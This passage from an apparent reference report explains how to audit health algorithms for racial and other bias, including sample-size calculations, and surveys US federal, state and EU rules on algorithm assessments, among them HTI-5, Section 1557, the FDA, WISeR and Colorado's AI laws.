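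Past spending helps to predict future spending, even when it reflects access to care more than illness. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one has spent more, a model that includes past spending gives that patient a higher score. Including past spending therefore makes the model better at predicting cost but worse at identifying who needs care.

The playbook advises organisations to focus on the label and warns that a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the choice of inputs can still reduce or increase the bias. With a good label, race or spending data may improve predictions for everyone, so their result does not mean that hospitals should always remove such data.

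### How many patients an audit needs

An audit can miss a real difference because it includes too few patients. For sensitivity, only patients who have the condition count. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two sensitivities and *m* is their average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The value 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, known as 80% power.

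For sensitivities of 80% and 70%, the formula gives about 294 patients with the condition in each group. If 5% of patients have the condition, the auditor needs roughly 5,900 patients per group to find that many. Smaller differences require far more:

| Sensitivity in the two groups | Patients with the condition, per group | All patients per group, if 5% have the condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% and 50% | 39 | 780 |
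| 80% and 70% | 294 | about 5,900 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,100 | about 22,000 |

A hospital could detect the large gap in the earlier cost example with fairly few patients. It would need many more to show that a sepsis alert is five percentage points less sensitive for people who speak little English. Adding patients to the larger group helps only a little. Even if that group were unlimited, detecting a ten-point gap would take well over 100 patients with sepsis in the smaller group.

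An audit that finds no statistically significant difference does not prove that a model is fair. In the simulated audit by Alu and colleagues, one model's sensitivity differed by 25.6 percentage points between men and women, and another's by 5.5 points. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. Alu and colleagues conclude that their audit can distinguish discrimination from random variation, but their 1,000 records were too few to reliably detect a gap as small as 5.5 points.

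Testing the label may require less data than comparing error rates. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares how easily a model learns each possible label for different groups. Its developers tried it on the cost example with 1,024 records, 3% of those available, and reported that these were enough to identify the least biased label. Small hospitals could use it as a first check, but they would still need data from more patients to measure how many people the finished tool misses.

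### When records do not include race

To compare groups, auditors need to know which patients belong to each, but many organisations hold incomplete data on race and ethnicity. The playbook suggests a method that estimates race from a patient's surname and address. Its developers intended it for estimating differences between groups and advise more caution when using it to classify individuals.

Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 80% for group A and 50% for group B, but one-fifth of the patients in each estimated group belong to the other. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the auditor would measure 74% and 56%, a gap of 18 points instead of 30, and would need more patients to detect it. Asking patients directly is more accurate, but some may not want to answer, and a hospital would have to wait for enough replies. Broad categories can also hide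 differences within a group. The 2019 study compared Black patients with white patients but could not examine overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

### Which measure should decide

Obermeyer and colleagues would choose the measure to suit the decision. Places in a care management programme are limited and expensive, so giving one to a healthier patient takes it from someone who needs it more. They therefore prioritise calibration, which here means that patients with the same score should have the same needs. In an emergency department, a quick first assessment takes few resources, while missing a critical illness can be fatal, so sensitivity matters more. At one large academic medical centre, they asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. The existing triage system caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

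This approach is sensible, but managers and nurses may disagree about how serious each error is. Hospitals should settle such questions before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose the measure that makes the tool look best.

Disparate impact, a theory in American discrimination law, offers another way to look at the choice. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how such employment cases proceed. The plaintiff first shows a disparity in outcomes, often by comparing selection rates. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the court accepts this, the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need, which is difficult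 without the employer's data or the money to train a competing model.

Health cases need not follow the same rules, but the 2019 experiments produced the kind of evidence the last step requires. They showed that training a model on a different label, with the same data and methods, could nearly double the Black share of the selected patients. Whether that model counts as an equally good alternative depends on the programme's purpose. It found more illness than the cost model, but the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model selected. A hospital trying to help the sickest patients would have little reason to keep the cost model, but an insurer trying to reduce spending could argue that the difference in costs mattered.

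## What US federal rules require of health algorithms

No general federal rule requires an American hospital to complete an impact assessment or an audit before using an algorithm on patients. Offices of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administer three sets of rules that cover parts of what an assessment or audit would involve. Each set applies to different organisations, and some tools fall largely outside all three.

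| Rules | Who must act | What they must do | Is it an assessment or audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software certification | Developers who seek a federal certificate for health record software | Until December 28, 2026, disclose facts about predictive tools and manage their risks | Disclosure, plus a risk assessment by the developer |
| Civil rights law | Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding | Make reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | Part of an assessment, with no set method |
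| Medical device review | Developers whose software counts as a device | Show that the product is safe and effective for its intended use | An outside review of the product, but not of a hospital's use of it |

### Model cards for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to join Medicare's programmes for sharing health data. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC can therefore affect nearly every hospital in the country by adding a condition to certification.

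In 2012, ONC began requiring certified software to show users the source of its clinical advice, such as a citation (Federal Register, 2025). This works for a reminder based on a published guideline, but it is less helpful for a model that learned patterns from patient records, because there may be no publication that explains why the model gave a particular patient a high score.

ONC addressed this problem in its HTI-1 rule, which it finalized in December 2023. The rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition applied regardless of a tool's risk or purpose.

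From January 1, 2025, certified software that supplied such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These are standard facts about the tool, and together they form its model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could use them like this:

| Facts on the card | How a hospital could use them |
|---|---|
| Who developed the tool and who paid for it | Look for conflicts of interest |
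| Intended use, and uses to avoid | Check that the alert suits the wards and patients the hospital has in mind |
| Use of demographic, social and health data | Find out whether the alert uses traits such as race, age or sex |
| Training and test data | Compare those patients with its own |
| Validation and performance | Set expectations for local validation |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Decide when to repeat the audit |

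Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, including those to validity, fairness and safety (Fox, in *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*). They had to keep the cards, their risk management practices and summaries of those practices up to date, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023).

A model card is neither an impact assessment nor an audit. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, and developers supplied the figures. Epic reported much higher accuracy for its first sepsis model than University of Michigan researchers found. A model card with Epic's figures could still have met the disclosure rule, though it would have given hospitals a specific claim to test.

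The risk management duty was closer to an impact assessment, because the developer had to consider what could go wrong and address it. But a developer working for hundreds of hospitals could not know how many nurses each one had available to answer the alarms. The duty also gave patients no say, whereas the NHS design would have given them one.

### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

On October 26, 2026, ONC released a rule, HTI-5, that removes the model card requirement and the risk management duty. The rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later and takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three amending instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed the rule in December 2025, when the model card requirement was less than a year old.

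The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Franco and Pitman (2026) in an article on ONC's year-end policy changes. The final rule removes only 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but went ahead with this one. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards in its brief statement.

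Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarises ONC's three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and other federal rules already covered algorithm safety.

Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital teams who choose, buy and monitor software, and these teams can use a card before any patient is involved. It is plausible that clinicians rarely use the cards, because a doctor deciding whether to treat an infection has little time to read about a model's training data, but counting how often clinicians open a card would miss much of its value.

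There is some evidence that hospitals used the cards this way. *ONC HTI-1*, a guide for people who manage clinical AI, includes the source attributes in its checklist for accepting a new tool. It reports that several large academic medical centres had adopted the model card as their standard format, even for tools they built themselves. This evidence does not show how many smaller hospitals read the cards, or whether a card ever led a hospital to reject a tool.

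State officials also defended the cards. The California Attorney General (2026) argued that they can reveal a tool's potential for bias by showing which patients' data it was trained on. The Minnesota Department of Health said providers might be unable to evaluate a tool properly without such information. A card would not reveal every bias, because a model trained on representative data can still have the wrong label. But an accurate card for the cost-based algorithm in the 2019 audit would have stated that it predicted cost, which hospital staff need to know for the second step of the label test in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

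The savings are harder to judge. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this is the present value of savings that continue indefinitely. Pennic gives the annual figure as $108.1 million, discounted at 7% a year:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The estimate covers developers' costs of complying with the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards alone cost. If hundreds of hospitals now have to request the same facts separately, they will take on some of the work, and developers will have to answer each request.

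Developers can still publish model cards under HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

ONC's third reason depends on what the other federal rules cover. The agency named the nondiscrimination rule and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) review of medical devices.

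### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funds. In 2024, HHS added a regulation about algorithms, 45 CFR 92.210. It applies to hospitals, other providers and health insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. HHS also began to count Medicare payments as federal assistance for this purpose, so any provider that accepts them is covered (DLA Piper, 2024). A software company that only sells tools to hospitals is not covered.

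The regulation forbids covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Organisations also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those traits (text reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). For each tool they identify, they must "make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination" (CustomsMobile, 2024, a website that republishes federal regulations).

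The term "tool" includes paper checklists and simple formulas as well as software, if they support clinical decisions. It also includes tools that determine eligibility, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. The kidney formula in the first section of this reference is covered because it uses age and sex. Tools for billing, staffing and scheduling are not covered when they are unrelated to clinical decisions, according to the National Law Review. A model that predicts missed appointments could therefore fall outside the regulation, even if a clinic used it to double-book patients who had trouble getting transport.

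The regulation does not prescribe a method, a measure of fairness, a sample size or an acceptable gap between groups. McDermott notes that HHS's Office for Civil Rights also does not specify how often to check a tool. In a letter to covered organisations, HHS suggested reading published research, using registries of AI tools, keeping an internal register, and asking vendors which inputs their tools use. The office would judge each case separately and might consider an organisation's size and resources.

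This flexibility is fair to a rural clinic that could never gather the thousands of patients needed to compare sensitivity between groups. It also makes the duty hard to enforce and plan for. One hospital might ask its vendor a few questions and file the replies, while another might run a full local audit, and neither could be sure in advance that it had done enough. The regulation covers two steps of an impact assessment, finding the risk and reducing it, but does not require the organisation to consult patients, publish its reasoning or get anyone's approval.

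The letter's advice to ask vendors about inputs also weakens ONC's argument that the nondiscrimination rule makes model cards unnecessary. Hospitals could learn from the cards whether a tool used demographic data, which they need to know to identify tools under section 92.210. HTI-5 ends the vendor's duty to supply that information, even though the hospital's duty remains.

### Testing the rule on a cost-based score

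Suppose a hospital uses a cost-based score to choose patients for extra help. Like the score in the 2019 audit, it does not use race as an input, and it has the same racial bias.

If the inputs consist only of past costs, diagnoses and prescriptions, none of them measures a protected trait. The hospital then has no duty under 92.210 to identify the score or to mitigate its effects. A vendor could truthfully reply that the tool does not use race, age, sex or disability, and the hospital could move on to the next tool on its list. (Diagnoses might raise a question about disability, since some of them describe disabling conditions, but the regulation's text does not settle it.)

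If the score also uses the patient's age, the hospital must identify the score and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The rule's text does not clearly limit this duty to age discrimination, so a careful hospital would also check for racial differences. The algorithm in the 2019 audit might have been covered because it used age and sex, as many clinical models do. A hospital's duty to look for racial bias in a cost-based score could therefore depend on an input unrelated to that bias.

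A hospital can apply a rule about inputs by reading documents, without patient data or a statistician, and can find formulas that openly adjust for race. But a list of inputs does not include the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, so checking inputs does not detect label bias. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a score that uses no protected traits, but its value in such cases depends on whether unequal effects count as discrimination when nobody intended them.

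### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, but in July 2026 HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under them. The new rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own Title VI regulations the previous December.

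Patients already could not sue on this theory, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations in court. That left only the government able to enforce them, as the National Law Review explains. Since the 2026 change, no one can bring a Title VI case over a hospital's cost-based score without evidence of intent to discriminate. State law may still allow a challenge, as New York regulators' 2019 letter to UnitedHealth suggests.

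The July rule's effect on 92.210 is only partly clear. The rule amended the Title VI regulations, while 92.210 belongs to a separate set under Section 1557. When ONC defended HTI-5 in October, it cited the federal nondiscrimination rule as a reason to drop the model cards, which suggests that HHS still considered that rule in force. A federal court had struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations, but those concerned gender identity (IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026)).

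It is uncertain how the Office for Civil Rights will interpret the word "discrimination" in 92.210. If the word includes unintended effects, a hospital has to reduce those effects in the tools it identifies. If it means only intentional discrimination by race, a hospital could argue that an accurate cost prediction poses no such risk, however unequal the results. The narrower reading has some support because Section 1557 takes its prohibitions from several older civil rights laws, including Title VI. But the duty to make "reasonable efforts" concerns what a hospital does about a risk, so the office could enforce it without proving that anyone had suffered discrimination.

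This dispute matters less for tools that use race openly. A formula that adds points for being Black treats patients differently by design, so a challenger has less need to rely on disparate impact. Title VI also does not cover age, sex or disability. The change therefore matters most for tools that do not use race but still produce unequal results, and a search for protected inputs is most likely to miss these tools.

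### What the FDA reviews

The FDA reviews some clinical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software for administrative support of health facilities, including the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of services. A hospital's cost-based score could fit this description.

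Another exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
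4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The hip-fracture model described earlier fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays. A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with a published list of dangerous combinations, and shows the doctor the relevant entry, would probably meet all four.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly. It treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or raised an alarm about an emergency, partly because people under pressure tend to trust a machine's answer. The agency relaxed its approach in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent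 alerts, such as those for sepsis, remain harder to exempt because a doctor with minutes to act cannot examine the reasoning behind a score. A decision not to enforce the requirements does not mean the FDA has examined the software and found it safe.

If software does count as a device, its developer often has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends testing AI devices on data that represent the intended patients and reporting performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. These recommendations do not bind developers, and the draft sets no limit on how much worse a tool may perform for one group before the FDA should refuse it.

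Device review and model cards overlapped less than ONC's reasoning implies. An FDA reviewer may see much more evidence than a model card contained, but only for products that count as devices. HTI-1 applied to predictive tools in certified software regardless of risk. Nonalgorithmic reports that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside device review and concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only minimum federal standard for them.

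A hospital that adopted the 2019 cost-based algorithm today could face very little federal scrutiny. The FDA would probably not review it, and the certification rules will soon stop requiring developers to disclose what such a tool predicts. The hospital would have to look for discrimination under 92.210 only because the algorithm used age and sex, and it might conclude that the rule did not cover unintended racial effects.

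### Rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies face stricter requirements for the AI they use themselves. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that several healthcare uses, such as diagnosis and treatment, are high-impact.

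An agency must test such a system before using it and complete a written impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the plan for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

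These rules come closest of all the federal rules to a complete impact assessment, and they resemble Canada's directive in several ways. Unlike Canada, the United States does not turn the answers into a score or require agencies to publish the full assessment. The reviewer and the official who accepts the risk both work for the agency that wants to use the system, so the process lacks the kind of outside forum Data & Society recommends.

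The memorandum applies to federal hospitals but not private ones. If a veterans' hospital bought a high-impact sepsis alert, the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to assess it. A private hospital could buy the same alert without an assessment, unless a state law required one.

### How Medicare checked its own vendors

Medicare began testing AI in January 2026 for prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before providing certain treatments. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run through 2031, according to Stateline's *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*.

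Private companies review the requests on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. They can receive up to 20% of the savings from the care they deny (Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*). This gives them a reason to refuse requests, so CMS needs to check whether their decisions are correct as well as whether they save money.

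CMS said publicly that it would monitor whether vendors in the pilot answered requests within 72 hours (quoted in Electronic Frontier Foundation [EFF], 2026). EFF, a digital rights group, asked CMS for records about the pilot, including any tests for accuracy or bias, and later sued to get them. The records showed that vendors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests in the first few months. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and medical providers reported that patients had waited in pain (EFF, 2026).

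A second set of records, released in October 2026, showed that CMS had acted on some of these problems. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, according to Nonalgorithmic. CMS did not announce the demands, which concerned late decisions, denials that appeared to be inaccurate, and an online portal that was not ready when the pilot began.

Nonalgorithmic also reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed the rest. Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have approved 62 and left 38, and the clinicians would then have approved 22 of those:

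22 ÷ 38 ≈ 58%

By this account, the reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes the same two percentages less clearly, as a comparison involving requests the AI had denied. The 58% figure therefore depends on Nonalgorithmic's version being right.

Even if the 58% figure is right, it is not an error rate. A vendor might design its software to approve only the obvious cases and pass every doubtful one to a person, and then frequent reversals would be expected. The reviewers could also be wrong about some of the 16 requests they did not approve. To measure the error rate, an auditor would need independent clinicians to judge a sample drawn from all 100 requests without seeing the earlier decisions. The figures do show that human review made a large difference to patients, so a shortage of reviewers would delay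 or block a lot of care.

CMS's checks on deadlines amount to a narrow second-party audit. As the vendors' customer, the agency collected evidence on whether they met its stated 72-hour standard and demanded changes when they fell short. The published accounts of the records contain much less about whether the algorithms treat groups of patients equally. When EFF made its request, it was unclear what data the vendors had used to train the algorithms or whether the pilot had any safeguards against bias.

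WISeR also shows the value of keeping records that outsiders can demand. Because CMS is a public agency, EFF could use freedom of information law to learn that four vendors had received warnings. A private insurer that sent its software supplier the same warnings would have no such duty to disclose them. The families in the nH Predict case had to sue UnitedHealth and wait more than two years for an order to disclose its documents.

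## What states, the European Union and other governments require

State law adds little to the federal rules for an American hospital that buys an algorithm. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required yearly impact assessments of many AI systems, including some in healthcare, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Colorado still requires health insurers to test some algorithms for racial bias. California requires privacy risk assessments, though not for most patient data. The European Union plans to require an assessment for a few uses of AI in healthcare.

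| | Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado's insurance regulation | California's privacy rules | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Organisations that use AI for major decisions about people | Insurers that use outside consumer data | Larger for-profit businesses whose use of personal data poses significant risks | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some insurers and lenders |
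| When | At deployment, then yearly and after major changes | Continuously, with a yearly report | Before the activity starts, then at least every three years | Before first use, with updates |
| Content | Purpose, data, discrimination risks, performance, monitoring | List of tools, management controls, tests for racial bias | Whether risks to privacy outweigh the benefits | People affected, possible harms, human oversight, complaints |
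| Who sees it | The attorney general, on request | The state's insurance regulator | The privacy agency gets basic information and can request the full report, as can the attorney general | A national regulator; public authorities also publish a summary |
| If an organisation fails to comply | Action by the attorney general | Fines, orders or loss of licence | Fines | Penalties set by each country |
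| Main gaps in healthcare | Federally reviewed devices, insurers, some clinical advice | Medical records | Most patient data, nonprofit hospitals | Most medical devices |

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that made major decisions about people, or were a substantial factor in them, in areas including healthcare, insurance, jobs and housing. An organisation using such a system would have had to complete an impact assessment when it deployed the system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It could have hired a contractor to do the assessment.

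The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, inputs and outputs. The organisation also had to analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination, explain how it had addressed that risk, list the measures it used to judge performance, and describe its monitoring. The organisation had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain, so a hospital would not have broken the law by leaving out information that a vendor withheld.

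The act's definition of discrimination covered unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. A hospital that used a cost-based score to choose patients for extra help would therefore have had to consider racial bias even if the score did not use race. After the 2019 audit, the hospital would have struggled to argue that this risk was unforeseeable. But the act did not require it to compare sensitivity or calibration between groups. It required the hospital to list "any metrics used", so one that had measured only overall accuracy could have listed only that. The act also required a separate yearly review to ensure that the system was not discriminating, but it did not specify a method.

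The attorney general could have required organisations to hand over an assessment within 90 days, but the public could not then have obtained it under the state's open records law. Organisations would have had to publish only a summary of the high-risk systems they used, the data they collected and how they managed the risks. Canada's federal departments, by contrast, must publish their assessments.

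An organisation that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days, which might have discouraged some hospitals from looking closely. But the act also gave organisations a reason to look, because if the attorney general took one to court, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care if it had followed the rules.

Organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data and passing on any suitable assessment from the developer. Much of healthcare had other exemptions:

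- **Products that a federal agency had approved or cleared.** This covered many medical devices.
- **Systems that met federal standards at least as strict as the act.** The act named ONC's standards for health software as an example. HTI-5, which removes the model card requirement, would have made this exemption harder to claim.
- **Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms.**
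- **Some clinical recommendations.** Providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, were exempt when a health professional had to act on the AI's recommendation and the recommendation was not "high risk".

Read literally, the last exemption would have made little difference to impact assessments, since only high-risk systems needed one anyway. A hospital might have argued that a sepsis alert was exempt because a doctor decides on the treatment. The attorney general could have replied that an alert with so much influence over urgent care was high-risk, but nobody had to settle the question.

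### The delays and the federal challenge

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations" (Ropes & Gray, 2026). He warned that it was complex and that different laws in each state could hold back innovation and competition. In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*.

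Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order in which he criticised the "patchwork" of state rules and used Colorado's act as an example. The order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Department of Justice to challenge them in court and other agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them.

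Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department intervened in the case (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Polis signed the act's replacement on May 14.

A working group that Polis had convened announced unanimous support for a new framework in March, three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not start the rewrite. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider concerns about overregulation, citing the federal campaign and the EU's decision to delay its own AI rules.

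Because the 2024 act never took effect, no Colorado hospital had to complete an assessment under it. Its history therefore provides a lot of evidence about political resistance to mandates, but none about whether yearly assessments would have cost too much or helped patients.

### What replaced the assessments

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management programme, as well as the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to report it. The new act is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's legal challenge could delay it.

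The new act relies mainly on giving people information and a chance to object. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Organisations that use the system must tell people beforehand. If it contributes to a refusal or another bad outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

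The act defines this review more carefully than many laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and know the system's limits and the main factors behind its result. The reviewer must also examine the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output. This review could correct a mistaken refusal, but it would not reveal that a score was biased against a whole group, because it covers one person's case and detecting such bias requires comparing many patients.

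Most of these duties do not apply to healthcare, because the act exempts HIPAA-covered organisations except when they act as employers. These organisations include most hospitals, clinics and health insurers. A provider must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify, so an out-of-state telehealth company might not be exempt. Exempt organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with other notices about patients' rights. They must disclose more if they use an algorithm to decide who gets financial help with medical bills.

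The exemption also covers a hospital's "business associates", companies that handle its patient data, when they provide services to the hospital. A vendor that runs a sepsis alert for a hospital could therefore be exempt from having to describe the alert's training data and limits. The act separately exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. As a result, the documents Colorado requires from developers will not make up for hospitals' loss of the federal model cards.

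Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. When a violation can be fixed, the organisation generally gets 60 days to fix it before the state can sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The rule granting this grace period expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. State discrimination law still applies, and a company cannot use the act as a defence against it.

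### Testing insurers' algorithms for racial bias

Colorado kept a stricter set of rules for insurers. A 2021 law prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance, including through algorithms and outside data (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The state first wrote detailed rules for life insurers, then extended them to health and car insurers in October 2025.

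The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires health insurers to keep an up-to-date list of the algorithms they use with outside consumer data, test for racial discrimination, and correct any they find. Outside data include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and data from wearable devices. The insurer's board or a board committee must oversee the work. If an algorithm informs a decision to refuse or change a requested treatment, a health provider acting for the insurer must have final responsibility.

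Since July 2026 these insurers have had to send the Division a yearly report of up to ten pages, signed by an officer who confirms that the company complies. A company that cannot confirm this must submit a plan to comply. The Division can fine an insurer or suspend its licence. The reports are confidential, which protects commercial secrets but prevents patients and researchers from checking them.

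This regulation comes closer to requiring an audit than anything in the 2024 act, because insurers must run quantitative tests and record the method, assumptions and results. It leaves the tests themselves to separate requirements from the Division. A vendor that will not show its model to an insurer can send documents directly to the regulator, but the insurer remains responsible for compliance.

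The main gap is medical records, which do not count as outside data. An insurer that bought a credit-based score would have to test it, but a model built only from medical records would not need testing, even if it had the same racial bias. The 2021 ban on discrimination would still cover the insurer, but no one could enforce it until someone discovered the bias.

### California's privacy assessments

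California's rules come from its consumer privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives January 1, 2026 as their effective date. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions, which include telling people about the technology and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

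A business must assess the risks before it uses technology to make a "significant decision" about someone. Decisions to provide or deny healthcare count, according to Wyrick Robbins. This requirement covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, a definition the agency defends in its *FSOR Appendix B*. An alert that a nurse reads and may ignore would probably fall outside it. Some other uses of personal data require an assessment because they pose a significant risk to privacy.

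In the assessment, the business decides whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. The National Law Review lists some of the required contents, including the purpose, the kinds of data involved, how the business collects and keeps the data, and which other companies can see them. This information could reveal that a clinic shares patients' details with advertisers, but it would be less likely to reveal that a model misses illness in one group, since a model can predict badly even when the data stay private.

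The business must regularly send the California Privacy Protection Agency information about its assessments, and the agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports. In a public comment to the agency, BSA, a software trade group, supported risk assessments but opposed routine filing, which it said would make California an outlier.

California's privacy law does not cover most clinical uses. It exempts medical information already protected by HIPAA or the state's medical confidentiality law, and it applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which leaves out nonprofit hospitals. Insurers must comply only for personal information that insurance law does not already govern. A company that infers people's health from their shopping or location could be covered, but a hospital running the 2019 cost-based algorithm on its patients' records would almost certainly be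 exempt. The exemption makes sense for privacy because hospitals already have strict privacy duties, but those duties do not require them to look for bias.

### State laws written for healthcare

States have also passed laws specifically about AI in healthcare. Diaz (2026), in *13 state healthcare AI laws to know*, lists 13 for the hospital trade press. Six laws that took effect in 2025 or 2026 show what legislators have preferred:

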